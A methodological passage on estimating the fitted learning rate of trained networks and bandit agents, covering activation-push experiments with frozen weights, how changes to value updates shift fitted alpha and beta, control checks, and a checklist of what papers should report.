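Foucault and Meyniel ran an experiment of this kind on their sequence-predicting networks. Because the networks output a probability, the researchers could calculate a learning rate at every step without fitting a model. For example, if the prediction rises from 0.60 to 0.72 after a one, the rate is 0.12/0.40 = 0.3.

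The ideal learner's rate in this task depends on its precision, or its certainty about the current probability. A surprising run of outcomes lowers precision and raises the learning rate. Foucault and Meyniel used linear regression to find the direction in the network's activations that best matched the ideal learner's precision. Movement along this direction had a median correlation of 0.82 with the ideal precision and −0.79 with the network's own learning rate on the next step.

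They then pushed the activations along this direction by five different amounts, adjusting each push so that the network's current prediction, and therefore its next prediction error, stayed the same. They kept the weights frozen throughout. Lowering the precision raised the learning rate on the next step, and raising the precision lowered it, roughly in proportion to the push. The effect disappeared in networks without gates, without connections between different units, or with untrained recurrent weights.

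A similar experiment on the volatile bandit could start from the volatility signal that Wang and colleagues decoded from their network. They fitted a regression to predict an ideal learner's volatility estimate from the activations, then applied the regression to new episodes. The experiment would push the activations in the direction that signals high volatility during a test with frozen weights and check whether α rises.

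Because a bandit agent produces choices instead of predictions, the researcher has to refit α and β together after the push. A change in how quickly choices shift is not enough, as the one-unit learner shows. Suppose it has one unit per arm, every unit starts at zero, and the researcher makes the same change to the update of whichever arm the agent chooses:

| Change | New update | Fitted α | Fitted β |
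|---|---|---|---|
| None | v ← 0.7v + 0.3r | 0.3 | Original value |
| Halve the reward input | v ← 0.7v + 0.15r | 0.3 | Half |
| Shorten the memory | v ← 0.4v + 0.3r | 0.6 | Half |
| Shorten the memory and double the reward input | v ← 0.4v + 0.6r | 0.6 | Original value |

Halving the reward input halves the values, so β falls and α stays at 0.3. Choices then respond less to each reward, which looks like slower learning. Shortening the memory changes both parameters. Only the last change is specific to α.

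Since errors in estimating α and β can offset each other, the researcher should repeat the recovery check with learners simulated at the new parameter values. The fitted model should also include any preference for one side or tendency to repeat choices, so that the researcher doesn't mistake a change in either for a change in α.

Pushes of the same size in random directions would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. The pushes should also keep the activations within their normal range, since a network may behave erratically in states it never normally reaches. Hattori and colleagues made comparable checks when they blocked plasticity in mice, confirming that the treatment had not changed the neurons' firing rates, the animals' engagement with the task or their preference for one side.

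If the push changes α as predicted and leaves the other parameters alone, that is good evidence that this direction helps control the fitted rate. If α doesn't change, the direction may still matter, because another part of the network could be compensating for the push.

### What a paper should report

A paper on an agent's learning rate should give readers enough information to tell which rate it measured and how reliable the estimate is:

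- **Which rate it means.** The paper should use "fitted learning rate" or "optimizer step size" at first mention and in figure labels, not "learning rate" alone.
- **How training worked.** This includes the optimizer, η and any schedule for changing it, the batch size, the number of updates, and whether the weights were frozen during the test.
- **What the agent trained on.** The volatility, the noise in the rewards and the length of the episodes all affect which α is best.
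- **How many networks trained successfully.** The paper should count separately trained networks, including those that failed, and not present trials from one network as independent examples.
- **How the fit worked.** Readers need the model's equations, its starting values, the limits on α and β, and how many estimates ended up at a limit. Wang, Ward and Zhang found that, with equally good arms, their estimates of β had almost no reliability across runs, which fits with the limit on β having removed nearly all variation.
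- **What happened to invalid answers.** A language model may reply with something other than one of the two arms. Wang, Ward and Zhang counted such replies as unrewarded choices, which can affect the fit.
- **Whether the fit can recover known rates.** The simulated learners should resemble the agents and do the same tasks.
- **How the neural results depend on α.** If a paper reports units that follow value or prediction error, it should repeat the analysis with several other rates.
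- **What an intervention changed.** A claim that some part of a network sets α should come with the estimates of α, β and the other parameters before and after the change, along with the results for random directions.
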